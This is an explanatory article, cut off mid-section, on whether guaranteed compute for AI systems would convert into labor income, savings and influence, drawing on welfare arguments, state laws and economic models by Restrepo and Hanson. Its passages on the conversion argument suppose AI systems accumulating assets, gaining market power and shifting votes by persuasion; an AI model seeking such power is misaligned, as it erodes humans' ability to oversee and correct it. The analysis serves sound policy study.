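# How guaranteed compute for AI systems converts into cognitive labor, earnings and influence

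## What guaranteed compute is, and the argument that it becomes power

Guaranteed compute is computing power that an artificial intelligence (AI) system would be entitled to use without earning it. The idea comes up among philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers who think that some future systems may deserve care for their own sake, or that people would do well to pay them or let them own property. Computing power is the obvious thing to offer, because software can't run without it, but it is also what AI companies sell. A system could use the same chip time that lets it think to write code for customers, trade shares or argue with voters, so guaranteeing its upkeep may also give it economic and political power. Whether it does depends mostly on how much a unit of compute can earn, how much of that the system keeps, and how much compute it holds compared with everyone else.

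### Compute, and what a model does with it

*Compute* means computing power available over a period, together with the energy to run it. Engineers measure it in operations per second (the additions and multiplications that a chip performs), in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in megawatts of electric power. A supply of 1,000 chip-hours a day equals about 42 chips running continuously. A *compute guarantee* is an AI system's secure claim to a stated amount or share of compute, which it does not have to earn. A model that a company runs only for as long as customers pay for it has no compute guarantee, because the company has not promised to keep running it.

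A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. Software cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chips combine these with the weights through many multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new token takes roughly two operations per weight in use, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. A chip that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would produce about 1,500 tokens a second, spread over all the conversations it serves.

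An ordinary program wrapped around the model turns its text into action. When the model outputs a command, such as to open a web page, run a piece of code or send a payment, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A model run in this loop is called an agent. With more compute, an agent can reason for longer before it acts or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, and many copies of it can run at once. None of this requires changing the model's weights. A model that nobody runs is a file on a disk that does nothing and costs very little to store.

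### Why anyone would grant it

The most general case rests on welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that machine minds could be conscious and could matter morally, and argues that many would be "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. A digital mind needs no housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would buy 120 months of life instead of one, which in a time of scarcity is a strong reason to give it to the digital minds. Chips also switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. More compute would give such a mind a longer subjective life, and the benefit would taper off only near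 the limits of the technology.

Other routes to the same conclusion, such as building minds that feel more intense pleasure or have wants that are very easy to satisfy, depend more on one's theory of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom think that together the routes make a fairly robust case. They do not conclude that humans should hand everything over. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They find that the last option does nearly as well by each side's standard as that side's preferred option, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. They recognise that it would be hard to keep such a settlement stable once one party could overpower the other, a problem of power that the welfare argument does not solve.

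*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious one would lack the unified and lasting kind of experience that grounds a person's rights. If this is right, the welfare case for guaranteeing compute fails for today's systems. The worry about power would remain, because an unconscious system could use its compute to gain power as well as a conscious one could.

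Guaranteed compute might also be a form of payment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems that it restricts for public safety, and to well-behaved systems for the benefits they confer, preferably once the strictest safety measures are no longer needed. Others see payment as part of a bargain that gives a system a reason to cooperate.

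The case for property rights is more practical. The forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that some scholars think AI agents may need legal personhood like a corporation's, because it would give them an incentive to behave productively and safely. The post also notes that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources lawfully and concentrate power, but it takes no side.

### What the law provides today

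No law in force appears to give an AI system a claim to compute, and no AI developer appears to have granted one. Companies have come closest with storage. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman have proposed that developers preserve their most advanced systems for possible revival, and thought that spending perhaps 0.1% of a system's running budget on this would be reasonable. Storage makes it possible to run a system later but gives it no compute to run on. Alexander and Simon (2026) use this distinction in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* to argue that even an AI with a legal right to continued existence could lawfully be suspended, as long as somebody stores its weights and state.

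The "right to compute" in American law belongs to people. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act bases this on citizens' rights to property and free expression. It covers AI systems only as things that somebody deploys, and requires anyone who deploys one to control critical infrastructure to draw up a risk management policy. A Montanan who set machines aside for an AI's benefit could perhaps invoke the act against state interference, but the AI could not. A similar bill in New Hampshire did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records.

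Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee. A pending Ohio bill would deny AI systems legal rights as property owners in particular, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

Some governments, however, are considering letting AI run companies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category of company operated by AI, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, found that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill had not become law by the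 end of September. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. Neither plan would give an AI any compute, but both are relevant to whether an AI that had compute could keep what it earned with it.

### The forms a guarantee could take

Two guarantees that are the same size when granted can have very different effects, partly because the world's stock of compute grows. If that stock doubled every year, a fixed amount that made up 1% of the total today would make up an eighth of a percent after three years. This loss of relative size is called dilution. A guarantee of 1% of the total would stay at 1%, and its holder would receive part of every new data center without helping to build it. How much a fixed amount provides also depends on its unit. Ten megawatts can run more operations with each new generation of chips, whereas a fixed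 number of operations per second does not change.

If the holder may rent out its compute, the guarantee is effectively money, because the holder can collect the rental price of compute (what others pay to use a unit for a given time) without any skill of its own. Restricting the compute to running the system itself removes this rental income, but the system can still earn by working, since running is how it works. A grantor who meant the compute only for rest or reflection would have to inspect and judge what the system was thinking about.

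The holder also needs defining, which is harder for software than for people. One set of weights can run as thousands of copies at once. Those copies would share one allotment if the guarantee were per system, but if it were per copy, the total would grow with each new copy. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes a close parallel in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026): because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their activity among many of them, which makes capital requirements for each entity ineffective. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights collectively, which would amount to a guarantee per system.

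Contact with the outside world matters at least as much. A system in a sealed data center has no customers and no audience, apart from the people who maintain it or read its output. A fixed allotment that one sealed system could use only to run itself would provide subjective time, which is most of what the welfare argument is meant to secure, but would give the system little influence. Guaranteed compute can also mean a share of the world total that a system with internet access could rent out, which would give it more influence.

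### The conversion argument

The conversion argument is the claim that guaranteed compute can be turned into work, income and influence, and so amounts to a grant of power. Hoel and Aguirre go further when they conclude that almost any rights for AI lead by degrees to the disempowerment of humans. For compute in particular, the full argument needs five premises:

1. The compute can do more than keep the system running.
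2. What it does has value for other people, or changes what they think and do.
3. The holder keeps the proceeds.
4. The proceeds can buy more compute or other assets.
5. The holdings grow at least as fast as everyone else's.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. A human worker has to eat and sleep before they have any labor to sell, but a language model needs almost no upkeep apart from storage, so nearly every chip-hour goes into producing tokens. How much useful work a chip-hour yields is still an open question, and engineering measurements and timed comparisons with human workers can help answer it.

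The evidence for premise 2 comes from the prices customers pay, trials in which AI systems try to earn money, and experiments on how much a conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions. High scores on skill tests are weaker evidence here than they may seem, because buyers pay for finished results and pay little for something many other systems also offer.

Premise 3 depends partly on law and partly on who controls the account. Statutes and court rulings determine whether an AI can own anything, and the records of agents that already operate with their own money show what happens in practice. Even if the law banned AI ownership, a human trustee or a company could hold assets and follow the system's instructions. In the Argentine design, the human promoter has unlimited liability for losses and would presumably want the profits too.

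Whether proceeds can buy more compute (premise 4) depends on the supply of chips and electricity, whether cloud companies accept an AI system as a customer, and what the purchases earn in turn. Assessing premise 5 requires growth models and data on how fast other people's holdings grow. This premise is easy to overlook, but a system can become rich while its share of the total shrinks, as happens when its holding doubles every two years and the total doubles every year. A guaranteed share of the total meets premise 5 by definition, even if the system never earns anything.

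Evidence against premises 3 and 4 does not count against persuasion as a route from compute to influence, because a system that changes votes by talking to people gains influence without keeping any proceeds or buying anything.

Alexander and Simon propose an off-switch as a remedy if the five premises hold, rather than disputing any of them. The authorities could suspend a holder that became dangerous. But their legal reasoning weighs an AI's rights against the human right to protection from catastrophic harm, and a system that slowly bought up assets through lawful trade might never pose a catastrophic harm for a court to consider.

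### The break-even condition

An AI system that pays its own way has to meet a *break-even condition*: its expected revenue must cover its full running costs. Suppose that it uses *h* chip-hours a month at a rental price of *p* dollars each, and that its other costs (data, software fees, transaction charges, human help) come to *k* dollars. It breaks even when

expected revenue ≥ *p* × *h* + *k*.

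A guarantee of at least *h* chip-hours removes the first term, and the condition becomes

expected revenue ≥ *k*.

In a hypothetical example, a system uses 5,000 chip-hours a month, or about seven chips running constantly, at $2 an hour, and has $500 of other costs. It needs $10,500 a month to keep running. If its work brings in $3,000, it loses $7,500 a month and soon has to stop. With the guarantee, the same mediocre work leaves it with $2,500 a month to save or reinvest. Whoever funds the guarantee pays the $10,000 compute bill and gets $3,000 worth of work done for it.

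If the compute can be rented out, the holder doesn't need to do even the mediocre work. It can lease out all 5,000 hours for $10,000, four times what it would clear by working. Its income then depends on the market price of the grant and hardly at all on the system's abilities.

A system with guaranteed compute can also lose all its money and keep running, so it can try again for as long as the guarantee lasts. A long run of losses would shut down a system that rents its chips.

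Competition would widen the gap further. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it, and they expect that the wages of digital minds could fall until they barely cover running costs. A system that rents its compute would then save nothing however hard it worked, while one with guaranteed compute, doing the same job at the same wage, could save what the other pays in rent.

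## Economic theory of what a unit of compute can earn

A system that may rent out its guaranteed compute can always earn the rental price. Economic theory suggests that in a competitive market it can't earn much more by doing any kind of work itself. Restrepo (2025) gives the clearest explanation in *We Won't be Missed*, which models what happens to human wages once computers can do every job. AI systems own nothing in his model, so applying it to guaranteed compute extends it beyond what he wrote.

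### Work by people and work by compute

The economy in the model consists of many kinds of work, and the symbol ω stands for any one of them. People can do the work, or computers can do it by using up compute. Restrepo writes α(ω) for the amount of compute that replicates one unit of human work of kind ω, where a unit is what one person gets done in a given time. If α is 3 for drafting contracts, three units of compute draft as much as one lawyer. The total amount of work of kind ω is

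*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω) / α(ω),

where *L*(ω) is the labor and *Q*(ω) the compute that the economy devotes to it. An infinite α means that no amount of compute will do the job. Output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work together, with constant returns to scale: doubling every kind of work doubles output.

Restrepo assumes that the world's stock of compute, *Q*, grows without limit and that every α eventually becomes finite, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The assumption about α covers physical work, since computers can control machines, and even work in which people value a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its client perfectly and never gets tired. He supposes that enough compute would make up for whatever it lacked, so such work would have a high but finite α.

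Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing forever unless that work also keeps growing or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded, as may be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support and (he suggests) academic economics. Benzell and Fradkin report in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that the word "bottleneck" confused some of the economists who heard Restrepo's paper, because people often use it for a small step that AI cannot yet do. His definition depends on whether growth requires the work, regardless of who can do it.

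Under these assumptions, compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using compute became profitable, however high the α. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price, and in Restrepo's economy compute is that partner. Supplementary work can stay with people indefinitely because its price need never rise enough to make using compute profitable.

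### What a worker is worth in compute

Once compute does all the bottleneck work, a person who does some of it is worth the compute they save. Most people can do several kinds of work, and they save the most by doing the kind with the highest α. Restrepo calls that highest α the *compute-equivalent units* of skill *s*, or CEU(*s*). With *H*(*s*) people of each skill, long-run output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*)*H*(*s*)) + *N*.

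*A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The sum covers the skills that compete directly with AI, and *N* is the contribution of people whose most compute-intensive work is supplementary and stays unautomated.

The formula is easiest to derive if all work is a bottleneck, so that *N* drops out. An hour of a lawyer's drafting then does the same job as α units of compute, so one can convert all labor into compute and add it to *Q*. This gives the economy a single pool of resources to spread over its tasks. Because returns to scale are constant, doubling the pool doubles output, so output is the size of the pool times a constant, *A*. Compute and labor therefore add together after AGI, whereas before AGI they multiplied each other's value.

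Under competition, each unit of compute then earns its marginal product, *A*, and a worker earns *A* × CEU(*s*), where CEU(*s*) is the number of units of compute needed to replicate the worker. If *A* is $2 and replicating a worker takes ten units, the wage is $20. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the worker to a rival. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than *A* × CEU(*s*), because at that wage firms would automate their work too.

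Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives nearly the same ceiling without assuming AGI, for any task on which AI agents can replace people. The human wage cannot exceed the rental price of compute multiplied by the compute an agent uses per hour and the number of agent hours that match one human hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an agent runs on one chip, and an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Other plausible inputs give ceilings from 5 cents to $10 an hour. Zhu offers these figures only as illustrations.

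### The step to a guarantee

Suppose now that an AI system holds *q* units of compute and sells work of kind ω. It produces *q*/α(ω) units of work. Each unit sells for *A*α(ω), because that is what it would cost the buyer to have other compute do it. The system's income is

(*q* / α(ω)) × *A*α(ω) = *Aq*.

The α cancels, so the income is the same for every kind of work that compute does. It also equals what the system would get by renting out the compute, so a right to work with compute is worth as much as a right to rent it out. This is an inference from Restrepo's equations.

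In mid-October 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a guarantee of 5,000 chip-hours a month was worth $13,700 a month. The table shows what the holder would earn from three kinds of work. Zhu assumes the two lower compute requirements for a small and a large model, and the third is hypothetical.

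| Work | Chip-hours per human hour of work | Human hours of work produced | Price per hour of work | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents | 0.05 | 100,000 | $0.137 | $13,700 |
| Reviewing contracts | 1 | 5,000 | $2.74 | $13,700 |
| Hard research problems | 20 | 250 | $54.80 | $13,700 |

An hour of research pays 400 times as much as an hour of sorting documents but uses 400 times the compute, so a unit of compute earns the same from either. If research paid more per unit of compute, other owners would switch their chips to research until its price fell.

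This part of the argument assumes only that owners can move compute freely between tasks and that buyers can choose between sellers. It applies at any date and does not require AGI or the distant future in which Restrepo's other results hold. Owners will move compute to better-paid tasks until every task it does pays the same per unit of compute. A task that people still do more cheaply would pay less than the rental price of the compute needed to do it, so a sensible holder would not use compute for it.

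A ban on renting out the compute may therefore achieve very little. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) shows that a recipient normally does at least as well with cash as with goods of the same cost that it cannot resell. Here cash loses that advantage, because an AI system can turn its compute into cash at the market rate by selling its work.

That market rate can change quickly. The H100's rental price on the Ornn index rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026, apparently because buyers could not get enough newer chips (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That increase would have raised the monthly value of the 5,000 hours from $13,450 to $16,400.

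### Earning more than the rental price

A system with a better model than everyone else's can beat the rental price. If the market needs α(ω) units of compute for a job and the holder needs only α*ₕ*(ω), its income is

*Aq* × α(ω) / α*ₕ*(ω).

A system that needs half the usual compute to review contracts would earn $27,400 from its 5,000 chip-hours. Its earnings would also depend on which work it did, since its advantage might be large in contract review and absent in research. Private information can also reduce the compute a task needs. For example, a system that already has information showing which of three designs will fail need not use compute to find out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by multiplying compute by a stock of reusable knowledge to get the effective scale of automation.

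The extra $13,700 comes from the better model, not from the guarantee. The same system could rent another 5,000 chip-hours at the market price, sell that work for $27,400 as well, and keep the difference. Its guaranteed hours are worth $13,700 to it because that is what it would have to pay to replace them. If no cloud company would accept the system as a customer, or if it could not pay in advance, guaranteed compute would be its only way to use its advantage and would be worth the full $27,400. A guarantee is therefore worth most to a very capable system that has no other access to chips.

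In this theory, such an advantage shrinks as the better model spreads. A chip can run only one computation at a time, but, as Zhu points out, copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Whoever controls a better model therefore gains by running more copies of it on rented chips, and each copy adds to the supply of work and lowers its price. Once the better model does most of the work in the market, its α is the market's α, so the ratio in the formula is 1. Even if the owner limits the number of copies, rivals who build or imitate a model of the same quality have the same effect. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), pay fell faster when agents could bid openly and when contracts paid flat fees. This result fits the theory, though the simulation is simplified.

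Secrecy and legal protection slow the process down. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition removes firms' ordinary return, and the lasting surplus comes from intellectual property. An AI system might not receive that surplus, because a company that owned the weights could charge the system a license fee to run them. A fee as large as the advantage would bring the system's earnings back to *Aq*.

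Market power is the other way to earn more than the rental price. Song notes that it can keep prices above the cost of production even when that cost falls towards zero. A seller has market power if it can raise the price by selling less, which requires either a product that nobody else can offer or a large share of the total supply. A holder of 5,000 chip-hours a month has neither, but a holder of 30% of the world's compute could leave some of it idle, raise *A* and earn more on the rest. The formula *Aq* assumes that the holder cannot influence the rental price, so it is least reliable for very large guarantees, which are also the most likely to raise worries about power.

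### Earning less

A system might have compute and skill but no way to sell its work. If it is allowed to rent out the compute, it still gets *Aq* and loses nothing. If it isn't, it earns only what it can get from selling its own work. A system without the legal power to make contracts would have to sell through a person or company that has it. Where many intermediaries compete for this business, they can't keep much of the money, but a single legally appointed trustee could keep nearly all of it.

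Buyers may also need people to check the work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI only if the compute, including failed attempts, plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do it. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, at $40 an hour, and checking the AI's version takes a quarter of an hour. The firm will then pay at most $30 for the AI's part, so it will use AI if the task needs ten chip-hours ($27.40) but not if it needs 20 ($54.80). A system that accepted $30 for 20 chip-hours of work would make $1.50 per chip-hour, less than it could earn by renting out its chips. Review also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. If buyers spend half an hour checking an unfamiliar system's work and a quarter of an hour checking an established one's, they will pay the newcomer $10 less for the same result.

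There is some work that people will not buy from a machine at any price. In *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, whose human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for. Benzell mentions the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, though Fradkin finds it easy to imagine a virtual priest. Such cases close some markets to AI, but they do not lower the income of a compute holder who can sell something else at the going rate.

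A shortage of customers across the economy would be more serious, because it would lower the rental price itself. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers an economy with a limited number of problems worth solving. When there are more problems than the available compute can solve, compute earns the full value of what it solves. When there is more compute than the problems require, and AI needs no human help, some chips stand idle and the rental price falls to zero. The income goes to whoever owns the problems, which in practice might mean firms with customers, data or permits. A compute guarantee would then earn nothing, whether the holder used the compute to work or rented it out.

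Garicano thinks firms can prevent this by turning vague needs into tasks that an AI can attempt, which he calls packaging. Suppose solving a problem is worth $10, AI succeeds 80% of the time, and packaging costs $3 per problem. The expected value is $8, which leaves $5 for the compute. If packaging costs $8 or more, nothing is left. Rental prices in 2026 suggest that compute is still scarce. Compute can also be plentiful while every task legally or practically requires a person. Garicano sees this in radiology, where unusual cases and legal liability have kept doctors in place and their pay at record highs. If compute outgrew demand in such an economy, all the income would go to human labor.

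In Song's simulations, the effect of better technology on the total rent from chips depends on whether compute remains the limiting factor. When compute is one input among several and demand for the product is fixed, better technology makes the existing chips more than sufficient, and their total rent falls from 64.28 units almost to zero. When compute sets a hard limit on how much the economy can produce, the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. These figures are in model units and are not forecasts. In Restrepo's model, demand for output never runs out, which is one reason *A* stays above zero.

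### Before the long run

The equality between working and renting can hold at any time, but *A* is a constant only in the limit. Restrepo finds that the path of the price of compute towards that limit depends on what holds automation back. If compute is the scarce factor, firms put their first units into the most valuable uses and later ones into less valuable uses, so the price falls steadily towards *A* and a fixed holding earns less each year. If algorithms are the scarce factor, the price can jump whenever a discovery allows a new kind of work to be automated, because every owner's chips can then do something more valuable. In a version of the model where AI also does research, technology keeps improving and raises what each unit of compute produces, so a fixed holding would eventually earn more over time.

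The result changes more if compute can never do some essential work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that certain physical tasks have an infinite α, and that output depends on cognitive and physical work multiplied together. Human labor then keeps a constant share of income. Bara focuses on workers, but his formula also has implications for owners of compute. If labor's share is half, quadrupling the world's compute only doubles output. Compute still receives half of the income, so the holder of a fixed number of chips would earn half as much as before, while the holder of a fixed 1% of all compute would earn twice as much. Earnings per unit of compute keep falling towards zero as the stock grows.

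In Bara's numerical example, where the physical α is finite but enormous, compute can take over all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. The dates mean little because the example has only about half a million full-time workers, but the example shows that a bottleneck could shape earnings for most of a century even if compute eventually removed it.

Other resources can limit the value of compute in the same way. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. If AI workers multiply much faster than such capital, each additional worker produces less. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a large increase in compute for AI research also makes the extra compute less valuable if there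 are no more human researchers. Commenting on Restrepo's production function, Thompson and his colleagues note more generally that doubling labor and compute will not double output if the economy also needs rare minerals that neither can replace.

They also show, however, that Restrepo assumes more automation than he needs to. Growth can continue without limit even if compute can do only some of the tasks, as long as expanding those tasks is enough to keep output growing. The price of compute therefore depends on how easily buyers can substitute what compute produces for everything else. If they can do so easily, *A* can stay well above zero even though people and railroads remain scarce. Bara's economy illustrates the case where they can't.

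Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. They point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. This objection weakens his predictions about labor, but slower growth in compute would benefit the holder of a fixed guarantee, because each unit would stay scarce for longer and the holding would make up a larger share of the world's compute.

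Restrepo assumes that everyone receives the value of what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality between the owners of AI and everyone else could give the owners overwhelming political power, and that pay might then depend on that power instead. In that case, an AI system with a small guarantee might earn less than *Aq*, because those who controlled most of the compute could set market rules that disadvantage it.

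In the limit, labor's share of income falls to zero and compute's share rises to one. A holder with 1% of all compute would then receive close to 1% of world output, far more than in an economy where most income still went to people. Restrepo's figures show how far away the limit may be. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would come to roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, so compute would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million just to equal them. If the stock doubled every year, that would take 13 to 23 years. The brain is only a rough guide, since AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain for the same work.

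Benzell thinks there is more than a 90% chance that labor's share of income will fall very far within a century of AGI, but less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. Fradkin doubts that results about infinity are much help in predicting the next hundred years. If labor still received a tenth of all income after a century and compute received the rest, a guarantee of 1% of the world's compute would earn 0.9% of world output.

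## Models of an economy of emulated minds

Unlike the AI systems in Restrepo's model, the workers in an economy described by the economist Robin Hanson own property, pay rent and save money. These workers are *emulated minds*, or *ems*, which are software copies of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell turns its inputs into outputs, and run the model on a computer. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the em would talk, work and want things much as the original person did. Nobody has made one. An em needs hardware as a person needs food, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it, so Hanson's economy is useful for studying how free hardware would affect a worker who can be duplicated.

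Hanson assumes that people can copy an emulated mind, run it faster or slower and switch it off, but can't extract its skills or merge two copies that have diverged. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because supply and demand analysis gives its clearest predictions for such markets.

### How copying sets the wage

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated mind, or em, who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills but not her savings, job or spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so it doesn't need a sponsor. She keeps making copies, which adds to the supply of contract lawyers, until the wage falls to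 the lowest income at which she would agree to another. A handful of ems who reason this way are enough to push wages down to that level, provided they can't conspire to keep them up. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the remaining lawyers are copies of one person.

In economists' terms, copying makes the supply of labor elastic: a small rise in the wage brings in a great many more workers. With people this takes decades of raising and schooling children. With ems it takes as long as factories need to build more hardware. In an interview, Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage that results, which amounts to

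wage = hardware rent + (training cost / number of trained copies) + inducement.

Hardware rent covers the em's computer and the cost of running it. The inducement is the extra payoff needed to persuade two productive ems to compete for the job. Two are enough because each can supply any number of copies.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as emulated minds (ems) and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. These are subsistence wages, which only just cover the cost of running the worker. Talent earns almost no premium, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do, since lawyers would no longer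 cost more.

Rest also becomes expensive, because an em who works eight hours a day and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware all day. A *spur*, a copy made for one task and then ended or retired, occupies hardware only while it works, which cuts the hardware cost of an hour's work to as little as a third. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work.

### Growth, and who gets rich

The em economy grows very fast in Hanson's account. World output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that industrial growth is slow because factories can multiply machines but not skilled people, so each additional machine adds less. In an em economy, factories can make machines and skilled workers at the same rate.

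Hanson estimates that rate in two ways, both of which Econlib quotes from the book. The first starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, the printer could copy itself in a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. The second assumes that the next jump in growth will be about as large as the last two, which gives a doubling time of one week to one month. Hanson settles on a month. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the first uses a printer to represent a whole economy and the second extrapolates from two jumps.

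Workers keep little of this growth. Hanson expects the share of world income paid as wages to rise, while Restrepo finds that labor's share falls to zero. Most of the money still goes to owners of capital in both models, because an em in Hanson's model pays nearly all of its wage to whoever owns its hardware.

At the start those owners are human. Hanson (2012) points out in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that if the economy doubles every week, investments do too, so even a small portfolio soon supports a comfortable retirement. People who own shares in firms that lend to ems do well because em wages go to repay the loans. People with only their labor to sell may have to depend on charity.

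Some *clans*, Hanson's term for all the copies of one original human, also get rich. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Early ems may have more experience and lower costs than later ones, so billions of copies of the first few dozen could fill almost every kind of job. A clan can also limit its numbers and charge more than its members cost to run, as software companies do to recover the cost of writing a program.

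Over many rounds of copying, selection favors lineages that earn the best long-term return on all their spending, including on new copies, skills and leisure. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself ends up with a small share of total wealth. One that makes copies just because it likes having them grows numerous for a while, then falls behind in wealth and eventually in numbers.

### The same job with guaranteed hardware

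Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces an exchange in which someone asks Hanson why ems don't buy assets, as he advises humans to do. The wage formula suggests this is partly because most ems would have very little money to buy them with.

Suppose hardware for one em rents for $2,000 a year. Training an em for a certain job costs $500,000, split among 10,000 copies that each work for one year, so each copy's share is $50. If the inducement is $20, the wage is $2,070. The table compares an ordinary em in this job with an em whose hardware is guaranteed and with a person who owns the same hardware and rents it out.

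| | Ordinary em | Em with guaranteed hardware | Owner who rents hardware out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $2,070 | $2,070 | $2,000 |
| Hardware rent paid | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Training share paid | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Left to save | $20 | $2,020 | $2,000 |

The em with the guarantee can save 101 times as much as its colleague. Its employer pays it no more, because the two do identical work and the employer could replace either with another copy at $2,070. The extra $2,000 is income from hardware, and the last column shows that an owner who does no work collects the same amount. Working adds only the $20 inducement. This is the worker's view of the limit that competition puts on the earnings of compute in Restrepo's model.

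The ratio of 101 depends on wages being very close to costs. Hanson's factor of four allows a wage of $8,000, at which the ordinary em could save $5,950 and the guaranteed one $7,950. The guarantee would still be worth $2,000, but the guaranteed em would save only about a third more than the ordinary one.

Cheaper hardware would reduce the guarantee's dollar value. If rent fell to $200, the wage would be $270 and the guarantee would add $200. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, as Hanson's growth estimate implies, a fixed holding would fall from 1% of the total to about 0.0002% in a year.

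An em could also use its guarantee to rest. Suppose spurs keep rented hardware busy around the clock and earn $2,070 a year with it. An ordinary em who worked only a third of the time would earn $690, far less than its rent. With guaranteed hardware, it could keep those hours and still save $640. The guarantee would then serve the purpose set out in the welfare argument, but add less to the em's wealth. If Hanson is right about selection, though, lineages that used their guarantee for leisure would decline relative to those that invested it, unless the leisure improved their work enough to compensate.

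Grantors can also choose how fast an em runs. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. At a thousandth of human speed, the hardware in the example would cost $2 a year. Hanson suggests that ems who can no longer compete could retire at slow speeds like this. A guarantee at that speed would keep an em alive but add very little to its economic power, and the em would experience less than nine hours of life per calendar year.

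### When each copy brings its own hardware

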